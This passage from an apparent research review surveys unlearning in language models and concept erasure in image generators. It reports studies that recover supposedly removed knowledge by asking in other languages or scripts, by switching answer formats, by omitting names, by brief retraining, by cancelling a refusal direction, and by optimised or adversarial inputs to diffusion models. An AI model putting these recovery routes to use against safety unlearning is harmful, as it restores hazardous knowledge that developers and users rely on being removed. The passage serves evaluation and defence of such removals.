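where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. The push stops once H reaches 70% of its maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is as uncertain as a choice among about 3,800 equally likely ones. After the model had unlearned 20 TOFU authors, the word overlap between its answers and the right ones was 0.039, compared with 0.379 for a retrained model, which still writes proper sentences about the wrong facts. The language model that judged the results graded fluency only on retained questions, so nonsense about the forgotten authors cost nothing.

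A person can at least recognise nonsense, but a program that passes the output on may not. A student who asks how virology relates to medicine and gets gibberish also can't tell whether the subject is off limits or the model is broken. A refusal would make that clear. Nonsense and refusals both reveal which subjects the developer targeted, which matters if the subject is a person who asked to be forgotten. For most other purposes, a refusal seems the best of the three, as long as the developer also tests what the model says when the refusal is switched off.

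## Other routes to unlearned knowledge

After unlearning, a model that refuses a question or answers it wrongly may still give the fact when asked in another language, in another format, or without the name used in the unlearning examples. Sometimes a little further training on other facts also brings the fact back. What returns, and how, is evidence about what unlearning does to a stored fact.

### Asking in another language

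Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested 174 combinations of language and script. They took three small models from the Aya, Qwen and Llama families and trained a separate copy of each in each of 27 languages, which gave 81 models. The training material included facts about the invented authors in TOFU. For each of the 81 models, they also trained a comparison model that never saw the facts to be forgotten.

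They then unlearned the facts in the language each model had learned them in, and stopped once the right answers in that language had become nearly as improbable as in the comparison model. For every other language they calculated

removal = (p before − p after) / (p before − p in the comparison model)

where p is the probability of the right answer. They left out languages in which the model could hardly give the answers to begin with. SimNPO in the table is a variant of NPO, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

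| Removal measured with | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the unlearning language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

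GradDiff has the best score, but that score, 110.5%, means the right answers became less likely than in a model that had never seen the facts. This looks more like damage to the model's use of those languages than thorough forgetting.

After RMU, Russian was the worst language for 27 of the 70 models in this comparison, English for 10 and Arabic for 6. With the other two methods, no language was the worst so consistently. The worst-case figures are probably too high, because each is the most extreme result among dozens of languages, and the models had little knowledge to remove in some of those languages. Neither problem explains why Russian was the worst so often.

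Unlearning a fact in one script can leave it accessible in another script of the same language. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers kept in the native script. For a question about which genre one author writes in, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in native script, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. This example is extreme, but over 16 training runs, unlearning generally worked far better when the test questions used the same script as the training questions. The gap was 6.05 natural-log units for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU, or factors of roughly 420 and 3,900 in probability.

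Their evidence on wording within English is weaker. After unlearning, the right answer was more likely when questions were rephrased with a modal verb such as "could" than with other wordings in 68% of comparisons. But the figure was 78% before unlearning, so these wordings seem to help the model in general.

The obvious remedy is to unlearn facts in every language, but this makes models produce more gibberish. Skow and colleagues tested this on models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of answers leaked the whole fact. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. The best choice of three languages came fairly close to the six-language result, with 20% leaking and 13% gibberish.

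### Asking in another form

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) kept to English and changed the task. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn well-known people such as Stephen King, then measured the probability of the right answer in four formats. One format asked for the answer letter by letter, which forces the model to use different tokens for the same word.

Gradient ascent and NPO used plain text about the person as training data, while refusal training and direct preference optimisation (DPO) used questions. Refusal training teaches the model to say that it doesn't know, and DPO teaches it to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table shows how far the probability of the right answer fell, relative to its starting value.

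| Method | Question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter | Question from the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Refusal training | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% | 33% |

Refusal training did best on ordinary questions, largely because the model had learned to refuse questions, including many it should have answered. The model's behavior hardly changed when it only had to pick the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

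The multiple-choice column exaggerates the problem somewhat. Chance is about 25%, so a score that starts at 71% can fall by at most 65% of its value. Gradient ascent achieved about three tenths of that fall, and refusal training less than a tenth. Answering letter by letter has no such floor, but scores can also fall because the model gets worse at spelling out any answer. That was mostly what happened in a Mistral model, where NPO cut letter-by-letter scores by 80% for the forgotten people and by 72% for the retain set.

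Ye and colleagues suggest changing the model's representation of the person instead. Their method redirects "Stephen King" to "Donald Trump", for example, so that when asked about King, the model falls back on a fluent answer drawn from facts about Trump. The probability of the right answer fell by 71% on ordinary questions but by only 29% in the letter-by-letter format, so this method's effect also depends on the format.

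In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) leave out the name altogether. They describe "the subject" by one fact and ask which of several other facts is about the same person. The wrong options are facts about other people of the same gender and roughly the same generation. Even intact models score lower on these questions than on questions with a name. On lesser-known actors, GPT-5.4 lost 21 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 17.

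They then used 300 questions and answers to make Qwen3-8B unlearn Elon Musk, and tested it on questions that didn't name their subject. Before the unlearning, the model had answered these questions correctly by working out who the subject was.

| Method | Word overlap with the right answer, name given | Right without the name | Reasoning names Musk | Right about related people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
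| Before unlearning | 0.311 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
| GradDiff | 0.282 | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| NPO | 0.112 | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |

In one case, a model that had supposedly unlearned facts about Musk was given a question describing the Hyperloop. It wrote his name in its reasoning and correctly chose the option about Neuralink. The unlearning examples presumably went from his name to the facts, so they didn't train the model against going from a fact to his name.

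Maharjan and Liu call this an illusion of forgetting. The NPO row is their best evidence. With the other two methods, word overlap on direct questions barely fell, so the model may not have forgotten much there either. Qwen also lost about a quarter of its right answers about related people. Most of its 35-point loss on Musk after NPO therefore looks like general damage, with only about 11 points specific to him. Llama 3 8B got only 35% to 40% right without the name, but its knowledge of related people collapsed as well.

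To test whether the model needs the name, researchers told Qwen not to mention it while reasoning. Accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell to 63%. They take this as causal evidence that the name links the two facts. However, forbidding some other word might also disturb the reasoning, and the model still answered most of the questions correctly.

The table covers only one person. In a wider test with NPO, models named well-known targets in over 74% of their reasoning. They never named the obscure targets but still correctly answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them, so a filter that searches for the forbidden name would miss those cases.

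### Why forgetting stays narrow and damage spreads

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, trace both failures to the training examples. Training on a few questions has to make the model forget the same facts however they are asked for, while preserving everything else it knows, which nobody can list. The examples need to distinguish the facts to forget from the rest, but usually they don't.

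One test used Llama 3.2 3B and 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. One direct question was how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reverse question was which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect question was how long into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as known if a model revealed it in answer to any of them. The models first unlearned the facts from direct questions alone.

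| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The reverse column is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks. All the reverse questions have the same answer, the Challenger disaster, so a model can get them right without having kept 25 separate facts. RMU's jump from 4% to 80% on the indirect questions is better evidence, because each of those questions tests a different fact.

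RMU also wiped out harmless facts about the space shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the model just repeated the word "Answer". RMU disrupted the model at every capitalised "Challenger" but not at the lower-case "challenger".

This looks like the kind of shortcut that image classifiers learn. In the narrow training data, "Challenger" appeared only in the examples to forget, so the model could do well in training by reacting to the word. An indirect question that omits the word therefore doesn't trigger this reaction, while the spelling puzzle wrongly triggers it because it contains the word.

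Peleg and colleagues then added reverse questions to the forget set and expanded the retain set with facts about the shuttle itself, unrelated questions containing the same words, and questions with the same sentence structure. The share of facts that at least one question could still reveal fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 16% to 4% for GradDiff, but remained at 100% for RMU. GradDiff's average score on what it should retain also rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, close to the original 51.1%, while NPO's didn't improve.

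Their own method trains the model to refuse, even when part of the old answer is already written. After the same Llama model had unlearned four topics in a row, questions could recover only 3% of the facts. Asking in French or Spanish, role-play and other tricks recovered no more. So training on broader examples can block many routes at once, including some that the training didn't cover. But a model may still contain the facts even if no question on a list reveals them.

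### Training on other forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that doesn't depend on finding the right question. Suppose a model has unlearned the years of 785 historical events. It is retrained on 628 of them and then tested on the other 157. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model now gets the 157 right, those answers must have been in its weights already, and retraining only restored its tendency or ability to give them.

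Under a strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if the resulting weights share no information, in the information-theoretic sense, with the answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed that fact, the weights should be no different from those of a model that originally learned 1949 and then unlearned it.

Their measure is

recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

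with both models trained on the 628 facts first. For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had picked up in its original training, recovery was at least 88% for all three methods they tested: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. This held for the historical events, for MMLU and for a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, as long as unlearning had cost no more than 5% of the accuracy on other material.

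The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing gets some of them right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery of 88% means a score of about 62%. That is roughly four fifths of the original model's margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge still came back.

Deeb and Roger got a contrary result when they taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then unlearned them. Most of the birthdays came back after RMU, but recovery was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same training, so those two methods may have left little to recover. Facts that a model learned shortly before the unlearning may be easier to remove. If so, tests built on TOFU, including the one in 174 languages, could underestimate how much survives when a developer unlearns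 something from the original training data.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) later found that erased knowledge resurfaced even when the further training was on a different subject, and that the network tended to return to its original encoding of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, regained nothing from ordinary text.

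### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning leaves less knowledge behind when a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, on the same outputs.

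When all three models were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the fresh network took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. The models behaved alike until the new training began, so tests of their outputs alone could not have predicted the difference.

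Fast relearning is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than Deeb and Roger's test, since the new training includes the unlearned material itself. The bilingual model may have kept only features that help with relearning, such as a good representation of Korean characters. But those features were in its weights and not in its outputs, so the fresh network didn't acquire them.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. A developer first unlearns the material in the usual way, then trains a fresh network to copy the unlearned model. This is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before the copying:

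new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network starts from scratch. More damage slowed relearning but increased the compute needed for repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

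The results on WMDP were less impressive. Gemma 2 2B relearned more slowly, but it lost nearly five points on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% as much as in its original training.

### A blocked entrance or several copies?

There are two obvious explanations for a fact that disappears from one kind of answer but turns up in another. The model may store the fact once, and unlearning blocked only the usual way of retrieving it. Lifting the block should then restore many facts at once, in every language. Or the model may store several copies of the fact, for different languages or kinds of task, and unlearning reached only some of them. In that case the surviving copies never depended on the block, and a developer would have to find and remove each one.

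The best evidence for a block comes from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), which translated TOFU into four more languages and used DPO to make Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B forget a few authors. The early and middle layers still represented the questions much as before. Most of the change was in the later layers, and much of it lay along a single direction. Cancelling that direction restored about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, across languages and without new training. Separate copies of the knowledge would be unlikely to all return together.

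However, DPO trains a model to refuse, and late layers could add a refusal to any answer in much the same way, so the result may not carry over to other methods. The models had also learned these facts recently, often in a single language, so there may never have been many copies of them. And half of the knowledge in Qwen didn't return.

Xiang and colleagues' language results don't suggest a single route to all knowledge either. When Qwen had learned the facts in German and unlearned them in English, its score on German questions fell from 90 to 49. But when it had learned them in Chinese, unlearning in English left its score on Chinese questions at 82. The Hindi experiment also shows that a block can depend on the form of the question, since the answers stayed in the same script.

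*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), an ablation study of facts from models' original training, is the main evidence that models store several copies of a fact. It found that different weights support the same fact in different task formats, and concludes that format at least partly determines how models organise their storage. This would explain why training on questions had so little effect on multiple-choice answers in Ye and colleagues' tests. But ablation can't easily distinguish between removing a stored fact and removing the path to it. If each format has its own path to a single shared copy, ablating one path would also remove the answer in that format alone.

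Deeb and Roger's result suggests that unlearning blocked access to the facts rather than erasing them, because retraining on some facts brought back others, so the retraining must have undone something they shared. They point out that their test could miss facts that a model hides in separate places. They also tested a harder case, a model that had learned to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others, and its accuracy on the hidden ones rose from 35% back up to 83%.

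Other studies show that something remains, but not where. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that a linear classifier could still read forgotten data from models' activations, which is consistent with either explanation. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), resetting one number in a small network to its earlier value partly exposed a suppressed feature. According to the study, language models may not work the same way.

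A block can also arise without unlearning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another and stopped giving some of the earlier ones. When the model had learned from repeated statements, the lost facts kept about 69% of the increase in probability they had gained when first learned. When asked about a lost fact, the model usually gave the newest fact instead.

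A model can also deduce an unlearned fact from other facts it knows, even if the fact itself is no longer stored anywhere in the model. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ana is Ben's mother can work it out if it still knows that Ben and Clara are full siblings and that Ana is Clara's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this with family relationships, where making one fact impossible to deduce can mean removing more than ten others. None of the four methods tested removed 80% of the necessary facts while keeping 80% accuracy on the rest.

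Blocked access seems the better explanation for models that have learned to refuse questions about recently taught facts. Facts from the original training quite likely have several copies, or at least several paths to them, and access to these could also be blocked. The difference matters for Lee and colleagues' method, which trains a fresh network on the old one's outputs. The new network learns only what those outputs reveal, so it should not learn a fully blocked fact. But if the old model still gives the fact in Russian or in multiple-choice tests, and the text used for copying includes either, the new network could learn it too.

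## What image generators draw in place of an erased concept

Blocked knowledge and missing knowledge can look alike in image generators too. After a developer erases English springer spaniels from a model, a request for a springer still produces a picture, perhaps of another dog or of something unrelated. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that these models draw something coherent even for a random string like "asdf hjasfk". A coherent picture with no springer in it therefore doesn't show that the model can no longer draw one. So they studied the replacement pictures and also tried several ways of bringing the erased concept back.

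### From noise to a picture

Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models. During training, the network sees pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this for perhaps 50 steps until a picture remains. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which let the picture draw on an encoded version of the text. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the standard way to combine them:

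prediction used = without prompt + α × (with prompt − without prompt)

The part in brackets is the guidance, which pulls the picture towards what the prompt describes. Cai and colleagues mostly set α to 7.5, which greatly exaggerates the prompt's influence.

### Two ways to erase a concept

Lu and colleagues propose that erasure methods work in one of two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the method changes how the prompt guides the image. The model can still draw springer spaniels, but the word "springer" no longer steers it towards them. In destruction-based removal, the guidance stays the same, but the method makes images of springers unlikely whatever the prompt. The word still steers the model towards a springer, but the model can't complete one, so it draws something similar that is still likely, such as another breed.

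The two mechanisms should produce different replacements. If the guidance no longer steers toward anything in particular, the images should vary, much like those the model generates without a prompt. If the guidance still steers toward the area around the erased concept, the model should keep drawing the same neighbouring concept.

To check this, Lu and colleagues gradually erased concepts with four methods and generated 25 pictures per concept. Two of the methods, ESD-x and ESD-u, train the model to respond differently to a particular prompt. The third, gradient ascent, here trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. The fourth, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. They compared the pictures using CLIP, a model that measures how similar pictures are to each other and to a text.

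The predictions largely held. Gradient ascent moved the pictures away from the concept but kept them tightly clustered. The two ESD methods spread the pictures out, and Task Vector did too, though less. After gradient ascent on English springers, the model kept producing the same distinctive dog, even when the researchers were trying to recover the springer.

The CLIP scores offer some further support for the idea that gradient ascent and Task Vector replace an erased concept with a near neighbour. With an ordinary prompt, pictures from these two methods matched the concept's name better (24.3 and 23.1) than those from five other methods (19.6 to 22.4), although a classifier rarely found the concept in any of the pictures. The scores vary by several points between concepts, so the difference is only suggestive.

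In a companion paper, *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, the same researchers call a consistent replacement a "memory sink" and argue that it was already in the original model. They searched for inputs that would make the original model draw four of these replacements. The search worked, and in three of the four cases the original model's pictures were closer to the replacement than the erased model's own pictures were. The original model could therefore already draw the strange dog, but this doesn't show that the dog was the most likely alternative to a springer, as the explanation requires.

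### Trying to bring the concept back

The main tests covered seven erasure methods. The most informative comparison is between gradient ascent and Unified Concept Editing (UCE). UCE directly calculates new cross-attention weights so that the model responds to the erased concept's name as it would to some other text, for which Lu and colleagues used an empty prompt. A third method, STEREO, searches for inputs that bring the concept back and then trains the model against them.

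The first six rows below give the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept.

| Test | UCE | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Optimised input | 71.2% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Extra noise at each step | 21.9% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Original model draws the first 5 of 50 steps | 42.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
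| Original model draws the first 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Unrelated concepts drawn correctly | 75.0% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

With an ordinary prompt, UCE and gradient ascent appear about equally successful at erasing a concept. The researchers then used 100 pictures of the concept to optimise an artificial "word" that would make the erased model draw it, without changing any weights. With this input, UCE's rate of drawing the concept rose to 71.2%, close to the unedited model's normal rate of 78.0%, while gradient ascent's stayed at 0.6%.

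This search can make a model draw things it has no word for, so its success alone doesn't prove that the concept survived. The test with a half-finished picture is more convincing because it needs no search. The original model runs the first few steps, and the erased model finishes the picture. When the original model ran five steps, the model erased with UCE completed the erased concept 42.7% of the time. The unfinished picture carries some information about the concept, but the model erased with gradient ascent also started after five steps and completed the concept only 1.1% of the time.

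The extra-noise result of 21.9% isn't comparable with the 4.4% for an ordinary prompt, because Lu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the erased concept. Still, a standard sampling method that adds noise at every step gave 16.9% for UCE, so someone could undo part of the erasure just by changing a common setting.

Gradient ascent's resistance comes with a lot of general damage, since its models drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time. Damage alone can't explain their failure on the erased concept, because a model that still draws about half of the other concepts correctly should also draw the erased one correctly fairly often. The loss is therefore mostly specific to the erased concept.

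STEREO does well until the original model has drawn the first ten steps of a picture, when the concept returns in 21.2% of pictures. This may be because STEREO trains against inputs that recover the concept, but not against partly drawn pictures. RECE, which builds on UCE, has a similar weakness. The concept returned in 7.2% of pictures with the adversarial prompt, but in 58.2% with the optimised input. Testing only the adversarial prompt would therefore make RECE seem much safer than it is.

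The final version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier steers the picture towards the erased concept at each step. Lu and colleagues report that this reveals traces of concepts even in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it may supply some of what the model has lost.

### How far the division holds

In one test, the researchers hid a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 69.1% of UCE's pictures and 61.7% of gradient ascent's. These figures are weak evidence that erasure failed, because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier scored the whole picture, including the visible parts of the original. The CLIP scores for the square alone, which are more useful, were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9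 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO.

Even these scores don't separate the two groups of methods neatly. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues class as an avoidance method, scored 23.9, lower than gradient ascent. Task Vector, which they class as destructive, filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* after the erasure of Van Gogh, though an optimised input brought erased concepts back in only 6.2% of its pictures. Lu and colleagues say the division isn't absolute and name Task Vector, STEREO and MACE as exceptions. They add that an avoidance method can sometimes produce a consistent replacement.

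The companion paper notes that gradient ascent and Task Vector learn from pictures of the concept without tying the change to a particular prompt, whereas the avoidance methods start from the prompt. This may be another reason why the methods differ, since a method that doesn't depend on a particular prompt might be more resistant to new inputs. This explanation is hard to separate from the proposed mechanisms because the prompt-based methods in these experiments are largely the same as the avoidance methods.

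The study is also narrow, covering ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Researchers still use that model as a standard, including Cai and colleagues in 2026, but it differs greatly from current image generators. Broader concepts may also behave differently. Cai and colleagues show that two earlier methods for erasing violence mainly removed bloodshed and left gunfights and riots, so a model that has had one kind of violence erased could fall back on another.

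### Choosing the replacement

A developer can also decide what the model should draw instead. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied how this choice affects other concepts. The methods they consider minimise something like

‖new prediction for "springer" − old prediction for the replacement‖² + ‖new prediction for a neutral text − old prediction for it‖²

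The first term makes the edited model treat "springer" as if the prompt had named the replacement. The second is a retain term. Earlier methods mostly used the same replacement for every erased concept, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

Bui and colleagues chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and generated 500 pictures of each. When they erased "English springer" by mapping it to an empty prompt, the model also got worse at drawing related breeds, while most vehicles, instruments and buildings were unaffected. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the model already drew poorly and which got worse whichever concept they erased. Erasing one concept could also hurt a second more than erasing the second hurt the first.

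They then tried seven replacements for one concept in each group:

- A synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the concept least effectively, as one would expect from replacing a garbage truck with a "waste collection vehicle".
- A close relative that isn't a synonym, such as a moving van for a garbage truck or a Clumber spaniel for a springer, preserved other concepts best while still erasing the original.
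- The general category, such as "dog", still harmed related concepts, and in some groups it erased the original slightly less well.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

A close relative probably works well because it needs the smallest edit. The model already treats springers and Clumber spaniels alike in most respects, so the edit only has to change what distinguishes them.

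Their own method, AGE, searches during training for a suitable replacement, which can be a mix of several concepts. In a test that erased five kinds of object at once and tried to preserve five others, AGE erased 98.1% and preserved 73.6%, compared with a preservation score of 78.0% for the unedited model. UCE erased 100% but preserved only 23.4%. Lu and colleagues found 75.0% for UCE when they erased one concept at a time, so the mild side effects in their study may not carry over to larger removals.

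Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, reached a similar conclusion with ten concepts, including Pikachu and the Eiffel Tower. Replacements that overlapped with the erased concept left too much of it behind. Distant replacements erased it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts, both closely and more distantly related. On average, the best balance came from "siblings", which belong to the same category as the erased concept but have incompatible defining features.

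The choice of replacement can determine whether an erasure works. With one editing method, a classifier still recognised a cat in 85% of pictures when the replacement was an empty prompt, in 92% when it was a fixed general concept such as "sky" or "ground", and in none when it was a sibling chosen by *SELECT*. Across nine concepts, the average recognition rate fell from 35.6% with the general concept to 0.5% with the sibling, while accuracy on neighbouring concepts rose slightly, from 91.6% to 92.5%. *SELECT* also adds other siblings to the retain set, so the replacement may not be the only reason the neighbouring concepts were preserved.

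Sibling replacements have drawbacks in other settings. When Zhang and colleagues used them to erase 100 celebrities with MACE, the share still recognisable fell from 2.5% to 1.6%, but recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep also fell, from 79.0% to 76.9%. The sibling chosen for one celebrity may be another person on the list, or someone the model should still be able to draw. Ordinary context can also bring an erased concept back. After "blood" was erased, a prompt with words like "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains, so Zhang and colleagues prefer siblings that don't share such associations.

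Not every method follows this advice. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which works on a newer kind of generator called a flow-matching model, replaces the concept with its parent category where there is a suitable one. Bui and colleagues found that this worked worse than using a close relative, though they tested it only on two versions of Stable Diffusion. *TEA* (2026) doesn't redirect the concept to a replacement. Its training prompts mention safe substitutes for nudity, such as dresses or robes, but only to mark what is safe, not to teach the model to draw them when someone asks for nudity.

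When a developer chooses what replaces an erased concept, the pictures are less useful as evidence of how the erasure works. If a developer redirects "springer" to "Clumber spaniel", the model should consistently draw Clumber spaniels. Destruction-based removal also predicts a closely related concept like this, but here the developer has only redirected the word. Lu and colleagues tested UCE with an empty prompt as the replacement, which is one of many possible settings, and a specific replacement could produce quite different pictures.

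A well-chosen replacement also doesn't make the removal permanent. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) retrained models that had concepts erased by one of six methods, including UCE and AGE, and found that the concepts often came back after very little training, across several base models. AGE better protects concepts close to a springer, but the springer itself may still be recoverable.

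## How to test a model after a removal

The first step in testing a removal is to specify the claim being tested. Image generators that had a concept erased with UCE rarely drew it when asked for it by name, but usually did when researchers gave them an optimised input. It would have been nearly right to claim that ordinary prompts no longer produced the concept, but wrong to claim that the models could no longer draw it.

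### Four claims of different strength

Most removal claims amount to one of these:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Not shown | The model no longer gives the output | Many sampled answers to the kinds of prompt that users will send |
| Not used | The output no longer depends on a named component | Changing what the component carries alters the intact model's output but not the altered model's |
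| Not reached | No route that anyone tried brings the knowledge out | A list of the routes, each also tried on a model that never learned the material |
| Absent | The weights hold no information about the answer | A record of how the developer trained the model, plus failed attempts at recovery |

A model can still show a behaviour after it stops using the mechanism that produced it. For example, GPT-2 small still picks the right name after a researcher ablates its three name movers. Anyone who infers that a behaviour is gone because a component is gone also has to show that nothing else took over.

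Tests of a model's outputs can't establish that knowledge is absent. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, took models that knew some invented facts and subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers. This hides the answers without removing anything, yet it passed all their output tests in 12 of 45 cases. The best evidence that knowledge is absent is usually a record of the training data, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but outsiders rarely have one. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate unlearning to an external observer.

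People often claim more than benchmark scores support. Yoon and colleagues note that WMDP only measures whether accuracy falls. RWKU, a benchmark about real people, includes many kinds of question but has no retrained model for comparison. TOFU has one, but some later studies omit that comparison and only count missing answers.

Examining a model's internal state can help distinguish knowledge the model doesn't show from knowledge it doesn't reach. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses this state to estimate whether a model recognises what a question is about. When a model had learned to hide its answers, recognition was 0.85, compared with 0.30 for things it didn't know. After unlearning with RMU, recognition in one Gemma model fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown things.

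The study calls this erasure, which seems too strong. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from RMU models with further training. They also note that classifiers reading these models' activations do poorly even though clever prompts can still extract answers. RMU scrambles the activations, so a classifier's poor performance may mean only that the knowledge no longer reaches them.

### What to compare the score with

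A score after a removal means little without the intact model's score on the same test and the score of a model that never learned the material. Skow and colleagues used a removal measure that combines all three scores, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of access that is left. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured leak rates on TOFU over 128 attempts. NPO's leak rate was 12 points above the retrained model's, and the original model's was 26 points above it, so 47% of the access was left after NPO.

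Retraining a large model without the forget set is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as the last version saved before the developer added the material, or a smaller model retrained without it. The developer should then state what the substitute doesn't capture. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses questions about invented people, whom no model can know anything about. This costs little, but the answers about invented people have to be about as easy to guess as those about real people.

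Even a retrained model is an imperfect standard, because retraining the same model twice gives different results. Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine small language models, made 820 unlearned versions, and compared them with retrained models that had learned only the facts to keep. For 90% of the facts, two retrainings of the same model differed by up to 0.93 natural-log units. A gap smaller than that between an unlearned model and a retrained one is therefore weak evidence that knowledge remains.

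The choice of questions mattered more. Some unlearned versions looked close to the retrained model on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, the supposedly forgotten answers were on average about 17 times as probable as in a model that had never learned them (a difference of 2.82 in natural log probability).

A test can also use too few facts to detect what a model still remembers. Yang and Yeung checked whether each version predicted the forgotten facts better than similar facts it had never been taught. With four facts of each kind, all the forgotten facts would rank above the untaught ones by chance once in 70 times. Because they compared up to 20 versions at a time, rejecting one required a result with a chance of 1 in 400 or less. The test therefore couldn't reject any of the 820 versions, however much they remembered. With 16 untaught facts instead of four, the chance of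 that ranking fell to 1 in 4,845, and the test rejected 498 versions. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were close enough to count as equivalent to never having learned the facts.

### Removing something at random

Any large enough removal will hurt a model, so researchers also need to know how much damage a random removal of the same size does. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text around them. Removing the directions that encode each word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 12.3%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar. The method removed up to 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space.

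The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and tried mean projection, which removes only one direction for each grammatical category. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal.

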